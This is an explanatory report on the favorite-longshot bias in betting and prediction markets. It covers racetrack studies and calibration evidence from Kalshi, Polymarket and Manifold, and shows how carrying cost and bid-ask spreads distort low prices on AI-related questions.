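# Favorite-longshot bias and low probabilities on AI prediction markets

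## What is the favorite-longshot bias, and what could cause it?

The favorite-longshot bias is a pattern in betting markets in which a dollar bet on an unlikely outcome (a longshot) returns less, on average, than a dollar bet on a likely one (a favorite). Most of the evidence comes from racetracks. The pattern also matters to anyone who gets probabilities from prediction markets, which are exchanges such as Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold where people trade claims on future events. If longshots are overpriced, a reader who treats a low price as the event's probability will overestimate its chances.

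The claims are contracts that pay either $1 or nothing. A YES contract pays if a stated event happens, and a NO contract pays if it does not. Suppose a YES contract on a company releasing a new AI model this month costs 5 cents. Someone who buys many such contracts breaks even if 5 in 100 pay out, so traders read the price as a 5 percent chance, called the contract's implied probability. The matching NO contract costs about 95 cents, and buying it is a bet against the longshot.

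A single contract can't show that a 5 percent probability was wrong, because the event either happens or doesn't. Researchers test calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. They collect many contracts that sold at 5 cents and count how many paid out.

At low prices, small calibration errors cause large percentage losses. Suppose a buyer pays $5 for 100 YES contracts at 5 cents each, and 3 of them pay out $1. The buyer gets back $3 and loses 40 percent, though the price was wrong by only 2 percentage points. The buyer of the 100 matching NO contracts pays $95 and gets back $97, a gain of 2.1 percent. At a price of 50 cents, the same 2-point error would have cost the YES buyer 4 percent. Before fees, the average return is the true probability divided by the price, minus one, so an error of a given size changes the return more when the price is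 lower. Researchers often report the bias as a return, so a forecaster who wants a probability has to convert it.

### The racetrack evidence

Most American racetracks use parimutuel betting. The track pools all the money bet on a race, keeps a cut (the "take") and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner. The less money people bet on a horse, the longer its odds. Odds of 9/1 mean a profit of $9 on a $1 bet, so the bet is equivalent to a 10-cent contract that pays $1 if the horse wins. In general, the price is 1/(odds + 1).

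Griffith's 1949 paper *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* compared the odds with the results of 1,386 races run in 1947, grouping horses by their odds and correcting for a take of 13 percent. On average the odds reflected the horses' chances well. But bettors put too little money on horses with short odds and too much on those with long odds, with the crossover at about a 16 percent chance of winning. Griffith repeated the analysis for races in August 1934, when bettors had far less money to spend, and found nearly the same curve, with the crossover at 18 percent. He linked the result to a laboratory experiment in which people overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones.

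*Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) is the largest test of the causes. It uses data on every horse start in the United States from 1992 to 2001, a total of 6,403,712 starts in 865,934 races, about 5.6 million of which remained after data cleaning. Bets on horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61 percent. Bets at odds between 4/1 and 9/1, equivalent to contracts priced from 20 down to 10 cents, lost about 18 percent, and betting on the favorite in every race lost 5.5 percent. Betting at random lost 23 percent. All of these strategies lose money because of the take, so the bias is the difference between their losses.

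Snowberg and Wolfers found a similar pattern in Australia and in Britain, where bookmakers set the odds. But they cite two earlier studies, covering about 5,300 races in Hong Kong and 1,700 in Japan, that found no such bias.

### Two explanations that fit the same prices

One explanation is that bettors like risk. They know a horse's chances and accept a worse average return for the possibility of a big win. The other is that bettors misjudge small probabilities, treating a tiny chance as a moderate one, as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory proposes.

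Bettors on 100/1 horses lose 61 percent of their stakes on average. For simplicity, this example attributes the whole loss to the bettors' choices and none of it to the track's take. A 100/1 horse at fair odds wins once in 101 races, but a 61 percent loss means the horse wins only about once in 259. If bettors know this, they must value the $101 returned by a winning $1 bet 259 times as much as keeping the dollar, while a person indifferent to risk would value it 101 times as much. If they don't know it, they may be indifferent to risk and believe that the horse wins once in 101 races.

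The same exercise works at any odds. Some curve of tastes will always fit the returns on win bets perfectly, and so will some curve of mistaken beliefs. More data on win bets would not show which theory is right, because each theory has a curve that can be adjusted to fit the single observed one.

The curve of mistaken beliefs is worth having in numbers. In the working-paper version, *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (2010), Snowberg and Wolfers show that a formula devised by the economist Drazen Prelec fits it closely:

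π(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.928)

Here p is the true chance and π(p) is the chance the bettor acts on. With an exponent of 1, the two would be equal. For a true chance of 1 percent, −ln p is 4.605, which becomes 4.126 when raised to the power 0.928, and exp(−4.126) is 0.016. The bettor therefore treats a 1 percent chance as 1.6 percent, and someone who pays 1.6 cents for a $1 contract on that outcome loses 38 percent on average. A true 5 percent becomes 6.3 percent, for an average loss of 20 percent. At high probabilities the distortion reverses and affects returns much less. A true 90 percent becomes 88.3 percent, and the buyer gains about 2 percent on average.

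### The test with compound bets

Racetracks also sell bets on combinations of horses. An exacta is a bet on the first two horses in order, a quinella on the first two in either order, and a trifecta on the first three in order. Snowberg and Wolfers saw that the two theories, once fitted to the win bets, imply different prices for these combination bets.

A risk-loving bettor cares how risky the whole ticket is. An exacta, a bet on which horses finish first and second in order, rarely wins, so it should be heavily overpriced even if neither horse is much of a longshot. A bettor who misjudges probabilities is instead assumed to estimate the chance that horse A wins, then the chance that horse B comes second if A wins. If both chances are moderate, the bettor should misjudge neither by much, and the exacta should be only slightly overpriced.

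In their worked example, A is at 4/1 and B is at 9/1, adjusted slightly to remove the take. These odds correspond to prices of 20 cents and 10 cents. The step-by-step bettor treats the contest for second place as a race without A, in which B's chance is 10/(100 − 20), or 12.5 percent. The chance of A first and B second is then 20 percent times 12.5 percent, or 2.5 percent, which is odds of 39/1. This matches the average exacta payout in the data for such a pair. For B first and A second, the same method gives 44/1, which also matches the data.

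Under the risk-love theory, by contrast, an exacta at 39/1 should win about 1.8 percent of the time because, judging by the win bets, a risk-loving bettor accepts those odds on something that happens once in 54 tries. The true figure is much closer to 2.5 percent.

Across the full data, Snowberg and Wolfers measured how far each theory's predicted price fell from the actual price of the winning ticket:

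| Compound bet | Tickets | Average error, risk-love | Average error, misperception | Share of tickets where misperception came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

The misperception explanation does better in every comparison, narrowly for quinellas and by a wide margin for trifectas. It still does better when observed frequencies of second-place finishes replace the "race without A" shortcut, although the quinella result falls to 51.3 percent, barely better than chance.

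A stricter test used exacta and quinella prices together. Their ratio implies the chance that horse A beat horse B, given that those two took the first two places. Over 60,288 races, the misperception theory's predictions were positively related to the actual results (a coefficient of 0.63), while the risk-love theory's were negatively related (−0.59). For pairs at 4/1 and 9/1 in which the 4/1 horse won, the risk-love theory gave that horse about a 40 percent chance of beating the 9/1 horse. In such pairs, the 4/1 horse actually finishes ahead about 60 percent of the time.

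This evidence counts heavily against a simple taste for risk. But the theory that fits better assumes both that bettors misjudge small probabilities and that they judge a combination one step at a time. A bettor who misjudged probabilities but first worked out the chance of the whole exacta would price it just as a risk-lover does. The errors also remain large, and Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge that neither theory explains exacta prices well at long odds.

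Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues (2019), in *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences*, reached a compatible result using more flexible methods and data from over 25,000 American races. Models in which bettors weigh outcomes by their true probabilities fitted very poorly, even when bettors could differ in their taste for risk. Most of the explanatory power came from allowing bettors to distort the probabilities. However, the framework assumes that all bettors hold the same beliefs, so it cannot distinguish misperception from disagreement between bettors.

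### Differing beliefs

The economist Mukhtar Ali proposed in 1977 that disagreement among bettors could produce the bias on its own. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008), an overview of seven explanations, shows that his argument also holds outside parimutuel pools, as long as traders disagree and have limited money to put at risk.

An example with 100 traders shows the mechanism. Each trader has $19, is indifferent to risk and bets all the money. Ninety-five of them think an event has a 3 percent chance, and five think it has a 10 percent chance. At a price of 5 cents, the five optimists spend $95 on 1,900 YES contracts. The other ninety-five spend $1,805 on NO at 95 cents, which also buys 1,900 contracts, so 5 cents is the market price. If the majority is right, YES buyers lose 40 percent on average, as in the earlier example, even though 95 percent of traders hold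 exactly correct beliefs and nobody enjoys risk. The optimists can influence the price with little money because a dollar buys 20 YES contracts but barely more than one NO contract.

Ali shows that the price of a longshot lies above the median trader's belief, which is a bias only if the median belief matches the true chance. If the five optimists are better informed than the other traders, 5 cents is too low.

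In *Does Belief Heterogeneity Explain Asset Prices*, Gandhi and Serrano-Padial (2012) fitted a model of this kind to racetrack data. In the fitted model, about 70 percent of bettors hold virtually correct beliefs and the rest hold scattered ones. They report that it explains prices substantially better than risk-love or prospect theory. It does so with very little disagreement, as only about 5 percent of bettors in the model would choose an extreme longshot over an average horse. They also found a much stronger bias in maiden races, which include horses with no racing history. Their model explains this with the same mix of bettors and more scattered opinions, whereas a fixed taste for risk or a fixed distortion of probabilities doesn't obviously explain the difference. If disagreement also drives the bias in prediction markets, the bias should be stronger for contracts on novel events.

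News can strengthen the effect. In *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects* (2014), Ottaviani and Sørensen imagine a market on a football match between Italy and Denmark in which traders further south are more confident in Italy. News that favors Italy raises the price of the Italian contract, so southerners can afford fewer Italian contracts and northerners can afford more Danish ones. For the market to balance, some northerners have to switch to Italy. The trader who now sets the price was less confident in Italy to begin with, so the price moves less than the news warrants. As a result, longshots stay overpriced and favorites underpriced, especially when opinions differ widely.

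### Private information

*Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008) proposes an explanation in which bettors are neither mistaken nor fond of risk. Many have private information about the race and bet at the last minute, before they can see the final odds. Those odds therefore contain more information than any one bettor had. Suppose three quarters of a large crowd, each acting on an independent hint, back the same horse. The pool implies a 75 percent chance of winning, but such a lopsided split among independent bettors is very strong evidence for the horse, and in the simplest version of the model it is certain to win. Favorites therefore win more often than their odds imply, and longshots win less often.

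The account fits the rush of betting just before a race, and the finding that late changes in the odds help to predict the winner. But it depends on the pool closing before bettors can respond to the final odds. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the bias would disappear if bettors could revise their bets after seeing those odds. Traders on an exchange see the price continuously and can act on it, so this version should explain little of any bias there. A variant that combines private information with differing prior beliefs still produces the bias when bettors can revise their bets.

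### When traders can bet against the longshot

Several other explanations depend on features of the racetrack. Hurley and McDonough attribute the bias to the take and to bettors being unable to bet against a particular horse. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's two-horse illustration, informed bettors stop backing the favorite once the take leaves them no profit. With a take of 15 percent, they stop when a horse with a true chance of 97 percent holds about 82 percent of the pool, which leaves its 3 percent rival with 18 percent. On an exchange, traders can buy NO, and the bias this explanation predicts shrinks with the fee. In Hyun Song Shin's explanation, a bookmaker offers worse odds on longshots as protection against insiders. An exchange has no such bookmaker, but traders who post standing offers also risk trading with someone better informed. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) attributes the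 bias to the track itself, which deceives uninformed bettors and then profits by taxing the bettors who exploit their mistakes.

It is harder to tell whether risk-love and misperception would cause the bias on an exchange. Both lead buyers to overpay for a longshot, but on an exchange anyone who knows better can take the other side. Snowberg and Wolfers suggest that the bias lasts at the track because it is too small to give bettors who know better a profit after the take. Without a take that large, correcting the price is profitable, but only slightly. The NO buyer in the opening example ties up 95 cents to gain 2 on average, and gives up interest on the money until the contract pays. Enough traders willing to wait would still push the price down to 3 cents. Where such traders are scarce, buyers who like risk or misjudge small chances could keep a longshot overpriced on an exchange too.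 The disagreement that Ali described could have the same effect.

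## Do Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold overprice unlikely events?

Researchers have compared prices with outcomes on two real-money markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, and on Manifold, which uses play money. The clearest evidence of a longshot bias comes from Kalshi.

### Kalshi: large losses on cheap contracts

Kalshi opened in 2021 under a US federal license and sells YES and NO contracts at whole-cent prices from 1 to 99 cents. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected prices for 46,282 contracts traded up to April 2025. They kept contracts that stayed open for at least a day and attracted at least $1,000 of trading. For each contract, they took the final price and, where available, the price at 24-hour intervals over the previous ten days. Every trade has a YES buyer and a NO buyer, so counting both sides gives 313,972 prices.

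Contracts with higher prices won more often, but people who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60 percent of their money on average, after fees. The losses shrank as prices rose, and contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Across all contracts, the average return before fees was about −20 percent. This average is negative, even though one trader's loss is another's gain before fees, because it counts every purchase equally regardless of price. The large percentage losses on cheap contracts therefore outweigh the small percentage gains on expensive ones.

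Bürgi and colleagues tested calibration by fitting a straight line relating the YES price to the gap between price and outcome. The line implies a true chance of about 3.4 percent at 5 cents and about 96.5 percent at 95 cents. It is wrong at the lowest prices, where it gives a 1-cent contract a negative chance, but it suggests errors of one or two percentage points near 5 cents. The line was less than half as steep in early 2025 as in 2024, so the bias may be weakening.

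Kalshi's records also identify each trade's maker, who posts an offer, and its taker, who accepts it. Takers lost 31.5 percent on the average contract and makers lost 9.6 percent. Takers pay more to be sure of trading immediately, and in this period only they paid fees. Makers' losses on cheap contracts are harder to explain, because makers should profit if the only problem is a few overexcited takers trading against them.

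Bürgi and colleagues built a model to find out what would make both groups lose. Each trader has a private estimate of an event's chance and picks whichever action looks most profitable: buying at once, or posting a better price and risking that nobody accepts it. Traders with extreme views buy at once, and those with milder views post offers. For an event with true chance π*, the average estimate is

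μ = π* + β(0.5 − π*)

where β measures how far traders' estimates lean toward 50 percent. With β at zero, traders disagree but are right on average. Makers then profit at every price, and most of all on cheap contracts, the reverse of what happened. The versions that fit best have β between 0.06 and 0.12. At 0.09, traders on average give a true 5 percent chance a probability of about 9 percent.

So the model needs both disagreement and misjudged probabilities, two of the causes proposed for the racetrack bias. But it treats disagreement crudely, giving traders' estimates the same spread, a standard deviation of 10.7 points, whatever the true chance. When the true chance is 5 percent, about a fifth of traders have an estimate below zero. Bürgi and colleagues reply that these traders act like other extreme pessimists, but acknowledge that the fixed spread is why the version without misjudgment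 gives makers their best returns on cheap contracts. The case for misjudgment therefore depends partly on assuming a fixed spread.

### Polymarket: the result depends on the average

On Polymarket, longshot purchases show a loss or a gain depending on how their returns are averaged. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. It counts any YES or NO purchase below 10 cents as a longshot and calculates its return before fees, as if the buyer had held it until the market resolved.

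Polymarket groups related contracts into events. "Presidential Election Winner 2024", for example, was one event with a separate contract for each candidate. The study averaged longshot purchases in three ways:

| Weighting | Average return | 95% interval | Average probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contract equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.24 points |
| By dollars spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | −0.23 points |
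| Each event equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.20 points |

The probability error is how often the purchases paid out minus the price paid, so a negative number means longshots were overpriced. In the dollar-weighted row, each $1 claim counts equally.

Whether the average return on longshots is positive or negative can depend on how it is weighted, as an invented example shows. Suppose one event has nine contracts whose longshots lose 20 percent, and another has a single contract whose longshots gain 40 percent. Averaging across the ten contracts gives −14 percent, while averaging across the two events gives +10 percent. If traders put 95 percent of their money into the nine-contract event, their overall return is −17 percent.

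Events with many contracts also lowered the average longshot return on Polymarket. Only 1,836 events had more than 25 contracts, but they held over 86,000 contracts in total, and their longshots lost 34 percent on average. Giving each event equal weight reduces their influence and raises the overall return by 10.3 points. Weighting events by dollars then lowers it by 23.4 points, because traders spent more on longshots in events where longshots did badly. The number of contracts in an event does not reliably predict longshot returns on its own, though. Longshots gained about 40 percent in events with two to five contracts but lost 2 percent in events with only one.

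The contract-weighted average is the most relevant figure for a forecaster looking up a single contract, but it is sensitive to which contracts are included. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only contracts due to close at least 30 days before their data ended, the average changed from a 6.3 percent loss to a 2 percent gain. With a 90-day cutoff, the gain was 31 percent. The dollar-weighted average remained a loss in both checks. That loss became statistically significant, with an estimate of 23.8 percent, when they excluded purchases at 2 cents or less from the longshots and at 99 cents or more from the favorites.

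### Politics, Sports and Tech

The overall figures also combine subjects that behave differently:

| Subject | Longshot return, each contract equally (95% interval) | Longshot return, by dollars (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16.3% (−23.3 to −9.4) | −46.2% (−68.3 to −24.0) |
| Sports | +2.4% (−0.9 to +5.8) | +18.1% (−74.7 to +110.9) |
| Tech | −20.7% (−35.7 to −5.6) | −18.9% (−42.3 to +4.5) |

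Political longshots lost money under both methods. Sports longshots showed no clear loss under either, and just over half of the contracts with longshot purchases were in Sports. The study's category figures imply that longshot purchases outside Sports lost about 16 percent, averaged across contracts.

Tech is the category closest to AI, which has no separate figure, but it is small, with 3,647 contracts in the longshot calculation. If its 20.7 percent loss applied to a 5-cent contract, the implied probability would be about 4 percent (5 × 0.793), or one percentage point below the price. The ends of the interval for that loss correspond to probabilities of 3.2 and 4.7 percent.

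Even that conversion may overstate the correction. Across all subjects, the contract-weighted return on longshots was negative, yet longshots paid out slightly more often than their prices implied, with an average probability error of +0.24 points. This can happen because the same error produces a larger percentage loss at a lower price. Suppose half of a group of contracts cost 1 cent and pay out 0.5 percent of the time, while the other half cost 8 cents and pay out 9 percent of the time. Their returns are −50 percent and +12.5 percent, which average about −19 percent. Their errors are −0.5 and +1 point, which average +0.25 points. A forecaster who saw only the average return would wrongly lower the 8-cent price, which is already too low.

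When purchases are sorted by price, Polymarket prices were too high on average in every band from 4 to 50 cents. But below 10 cents the error was never more than about half a point, so contracts bought at 5 cents won at least about 4.5 percent of the time on average. The largest overpricing, 5.9 points, was in the band starting at 35 cents, well outside the usual definition of a longshot.

This pattern doesn't fit well with the theory that traders misjudge small probabilities, which, according to Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, predicts the greatest distortion at the extremes. The absence of a bias in Sports also fits that theory poorly. A taste for risk doesn't clearly explain the results any better. Accounts with an unusually strong record of buying longshots lost 22.0 percent on their next month's longshot purchases, and other accounts lost 20.3 percent, so the losses do not fall mainly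 on a distinct group of gamblers. The study also found losses in markets without reported fees, in markets with shared collateral and after heavy trading. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe consider the results compatible with disagreement among traders, but they did not test that explanation.

### How the bias varies with subject and time

A return mixes the size of an error with the level of the price. The calibration slope avoids this by comparing log odds. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p), and the slope is the number b in

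logit(true chance) = a + b × logit(price)

When a is zero, a slope of 1 means prices match outcomes. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50 percent, so longshots are overpriced and favorites underpriced. A slope below 1 means the opposite.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, estimated slopes from 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. These are some of the Kalshi results, by time left until the contract closed:

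| Subject | Under 1 hour | 1–2 days | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

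Political contracts stand out, with a slope of 1.83. If a is zero, a political contract priced at 70 cents has a true chance of about 83 percent. Polymarket's political prices showed the same tendency, with an average slope of 1.45, compared with 1.06 for both sports and crypto. Five of the six Kalshi subjects had slopes of 1.2 or higher more than a month before closing, which matters for AI questions with distant deadlines.

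Two narrower studies also found that the bias depends on timing. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) reports that longshots in Polymarket's daily temperature markets were overpriced mainly when the outcome was still far off. In the last 1 to 12 hours, the main error was overpriced favorites, which agrees with Le's low slopes for Kalshi weather contracts near closing. For sports, *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that calibration does not change steadily in one direction as expiry approaches.

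Le's political slopes seem to conflict with Bürgi and colleagues, who found no statistically clear relation between price and error in Kalshi's political contracts. Weighting may explain part of the difference, since Le's slopes give large trades more influence, and weighting all trades equally lowers the political slope by 0.33 on average. Sampling error also matters, as Le estimates that roughly half of the variation among the detailed slopes, which also split trades by size, is noise.

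None of Le's categories covers AI or technology. On Polymarket, technology launches fall into a leftover group called "Other", which Le leaves out of the comparison. A forecaster who uses one of Le's slopes to adjust an AI price has to assume that AI questions behave like those about politics or another of Le's subjects. The slopes also come only from trades between 5 and 95 cents, so they provide no direct evidence about a contract at 2 cents.

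### Manifold: overpriced longshots or overpriced YES?

On Manifold, any user can open a question, and others bet on it with a play currency called mana. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a post from August 2026, compared prices with outcomes and found that prices overestimated the chance of YES by about 8 percentage points three days after a question opened. The gap was about 6 points halfway through the question's duration. Three days before resolution, it was about 1 point.

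The post also scored individual topics using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, converted into a skill score. A skill score of 0 means that prices were no more accurate than forecasting the topic's overall YES rate for every question, and 1 means perfect forecasts.

| Topic | Questions | Resolved YES | Skill, early | Skill, midpoint | Skill, late |
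|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| LLMs | 316 | 33.5% | 0.113 | 0.323 | 0.667 |

Early prices on AI questions were thus only modestly more accurate than a forecast of 32 percent for every question. These scores measure overall accuracy, so they do not show whether the low prices were too high.

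These figures are provisional. The author had removed questions that lasted less than seven days or attracted fewer than three traders. A reader pointed out that this introduced look-ahead bias, because nobody could have known either fact when the early prices were set. This bias could easily exaggerate the overestimate of YES. For example, a question about whether a company will release a model this year can resolve YES at any time, but usually resolves NO only at the deadline. Dropping questions that ended quickly would then remove more YES results than NO results. The author tried to repair the filters, found it difficult, and said the post would go back to draft.

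Even if the 8-point figure were exact, it would not establish a longshot bias, because YES contracts could be overpriced at high prices as well as low ones. For example, YES contracts priced at 10 and 90 cents might be worth 8 and 88 cents, which would be a general tilt toward YES. Under a longshot bias, they might instead be worth 8 and 92 cents. The 10-cent YES contract is overpriced by 2 cents in both cases, so the test is the 10-cent NO contract, which is the other side of the 90-cent YES contract. It is worth 12 cents under the tilt, which makes it underpriced, but only 8 cents under the longshot bias.

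Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, separated the tilt toward YES from longshot bias on Manifold. They mainly studied questions that users ask about their own lives, such as whether they will finish a draft by Friday. Final prices on those questions overstated YES by 4.4 points. For comparison, they used 6,272 questions about outside events, a group that would include most AI questions. Final prices on these were nearly right on average, overstating YES by only 0.9 points, but the calibration slope of 1.32 means they were still too close to 50 percent, as a longshot bias implies.

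Their data also suggest that some of the early tilt came from Manifold's default opening price of 50 percent. Ninety percent of these outside questions opened at that price, but only 42 percent resolved YES, so prices were about 8 points too high on average before anyone had traded.

Bürgi and colleagues fitted a line to Kalshi data on all subjects and found almost no pricing error at 50 cents and errors of similar size at 5 and 95 cents, which is the pattern of a longshot bias. Their results for politics and entertainment look more like a tilt toward YES, which was too expensive across most or all of the price range. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, also found a tilt in 41.6 million Kalshi trades, with traders betting too heavily on YES in markets that mostly end in NO. On an AI question, a tilt and a longshot bias both raise the price of YES when YES is the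 unlikely outcome, but when NO is unlikely, the tilt lowers its price and the longshot bias raises it.

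## What else distorts a small price on an AI question?

A low price can stay too high even when traders know the event's true chance, because anyone who bets against a longshot gives up the interest on nearly a dollar per contract until it settles. Many AI questions have deadlines years away, and over that time the lost interest can exceed the one- or two-point errors that researchers found in Kalshi prices near 5 cents.

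### Carrying cost

Suppose an event has true chance q, money earns interest at rate r elsewhere, and the contract pays out in T years. A dollar that arrives in T years is worth 1/(1 + r)^T dollars today. The YES contract pays that dollar with chance q, so a trader who is indifferent to risk will pay at most

q / (1 + r)^T

The NO contract pays with chance 1 − q, which makes it worth (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T today. It costs $1 minus the YES price, so buying it is profitable only when the YES price is above

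1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)^T

At any price between these two limits, a trader who knows the true chance gains nothing by buying either side. The table gives the range for a true chance of 1 percent when money earns 5 percent a year elsewhere. In the last column, the exchange pays 3.5 percent on open positions, so the trader gives up about 1.5 percent a year.

| Time until payout | Range if positions earn nothing | Approximate range if positions earn 3.5% |
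|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.99 to 2.2 cents | 1.0 to 1.4 cents |
| 1 year | 0.95 to 5.7 cents | 0.99 to 2.4 cents |
| 2 years | 0.91 to 10.2 cents | 0.97 to 3.8 cents |
| 5 years | 0.78 to 22.4 cents | 0.93 to 7.9 cents |

Nearly all of each range lies above the true chance, so carrying cost can leave a longshot far too expensive but rarely too cheap. The formula gives only limits, so a five-year contract on a 1 percent event could trade at 1 cent or at 20. Something else, such as a few optimistic buyers, has to raise the price, and the carrying cost then removes the incentive to bring it back down. T is the time until a trader expects to get the money back, which may be well before the deadline. For example, someone who expects the price to fall next month can buy NO now and sell it then.

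Page and Clemen derived this range in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013) and asked where in it the price would settle. In their model, carrying cost discourages buyers of the favorite more than buyers of the longshot, because the favorite costs more. A higher carrying cost therefore moves the price toward 50 percent if the distribution of traders' opinions has a single peak.

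They tested the idea on 512,612 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a real-money exchange that has since closed. Contracts at 20 cents paid out 15.3 percent of the time, and contracts at 80 cents paid out 87.4 percent of the time. The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained, in political and non-political markets alike. Interest may not be the only cause, because traders may also disagree more about distant events, which could produce the same pattern.

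The model also fails at the lowest prices, where Intrade's contracts were priced about right. With a year to go and interest at 5 percent, nobody in the model pays more than 95.2 cents for NO, even if the event is impossible, so NO buyers would never push YES below 4.8 cents. Page and Clemen suggest that traders active at extreme prices may have unusually low carrying costs, or may trade for reasons other than profit. They find the first explanation unsatisfying, since no rational trader should value money at less than the market interest rate.

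Some exchanges now pay interest that offsets part of the carrying cost. In December 2026, Kalshi was paying a variable 3.5 percent a year on both cash and open positions to eligible US users with an average monthly balance of at least $250. For those users, the last column of the table is the better guide, and the range disappears if they could earn only 3.5 percent elsewhere. Polymarket pays a 4 percent "holding reward" on selected events, with the stated aim of keeping long-term prices accurate. In March 2026 its list had 13 events, all about politics or geopolitics and none about AI. Traders bear the full carrying cost on an AI contract without the reward, so the same distant question could trade higher on Polymarket than on Kalshi even if traders on both exchanges had the same beliefs.

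### Do cheaper trading conditions remove the bias?

If the expense of betting against longshots keeps them overpriced, they should lose less money where that expense is lower. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe compared longshot returns on Polymarket under different conditions:

| Longshot purchases | Return, each contract equally | Return, by dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral not shared | −5.9% | −9.8% |
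| Collateral shared | −7.8% | −25.8% |
| No fee reported | −5.2% | −20.8% |
| Fee reported | −13.0% | +10.0% |
| Least previous trading | not reported | −4.1% |
| Most previous trading | not reported | −28.7% |
| Buyer posted the offer | −3.5% | −17.6% |
| Buyer accepted an offer | −31.2% | −22.2% |

Shared collateral reduces the cash a seller needs. In an election with three candidates, creating a YES and a NO contract for each one normally takes $3. Because only one candidate can win, shared collateral lets a seller create one YES contract on each candidate for $1. This should make it easier to sell overpriced longshots, yet longshots lost more in events with shared collateral. Longshots also lost money where Polymarket reported no fee, and in dollar terms they lost most in the markets with the heaviest previous trading.

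These results do not show that shared collateral or heavy trading makes the bias worse, because the study compares different events rather than the same event before and after a rule change. Events with shared collateral have several competing outcomes, and longshots in Polymarket's largest groups of contracts did especially badly, so the number of outcomes may explain some of the difference. Markets with heavy trading in earlier months must have been open for a while, so they may include more of the distant questions where carrying cost matters most. The fee comparison uses a label for the whole market, not the fee on each trade.

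The collateral test also covers only part of the carrying cost. Sharing collateral reduces how much money a seller must commit, but that money still earns nothing until the event resolves. The study doesn't adjust returns for the time between purchase and payout, so it can't show whether longshots with distant deadlines lose more.

The last two rows separate buyers who posted an offer and waited (makers) from those who accepted a seller's price (takers). When each contract counts equally, takers lost almost nine times as much as makers, so much of the average loss seems to be the cost of trading immediately. When contracts are weighted by dollars, the gap is small, and makers also took a large loss.

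One possible reason is that makers leave old offers standing after bad news, and better-informed sellers accept them. If so, prices should fall soon after the purchase. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe followed one set of longshot purchases, worth $64.6 million, made through posted offers. At trading prices five minutes later, these purchases were worth 4.9 percent more than the buyers had paid, and a day later they were worth 6.6 percent more. At resolution they had lost 36.3 percent. This doesn't rule out old offers as a cause, but it suggests that an overpriced longshot can stay overpriced for at least a day.

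### Bid, ask and midpoint

A contract's price can mean the bid (the highest price a buyer offers), the ask (the lowest price a seller accepts), or the midpoint (the average of the two). For a longshot, the implied probability can be several times higher under one of these than under another.

On 4 November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered contracts on eight outcomes for the stock-market launch of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The page shows the prices for buying YES and NO. A YES and a NO contract together always pay $1, so an offer to sell NO at 99.4 cents is the same as a bid of 0.6 cents for YES. The last two columns are calculated using that rule.

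| Outcome | YES ask | NO ask | YES bid | YES midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1.25 trillion | 2.4 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 7.8 | 94.9 | 5.1 | 6.45 |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 68.3 | 37.3 | 62.7 | 65.5 |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 21.0 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 18.0 |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 11.1 | 96.8 | 3.2 | 7.15 |
| $2.25–2.50 trillion | 0.6 | 99.7 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| $2.50 trillion or more | 0.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
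| No IPO by end of 2027 | 2.5 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Total | 114.0 | 712.2 | 87.8 | 100.9 |

Exactly one of the outcomes will happen, so their true chances add up to 100 percent, but the YES asks add up to 114. Someone who reads the asks as probabilities overestimates by 14 points in total, and 7.3 of those points fall on the six cheapest outcomes. The combined implied chance of those six is 24.7 percent at the asks, 17.4 percent at the midpoints and 10.1 percent at the bids.

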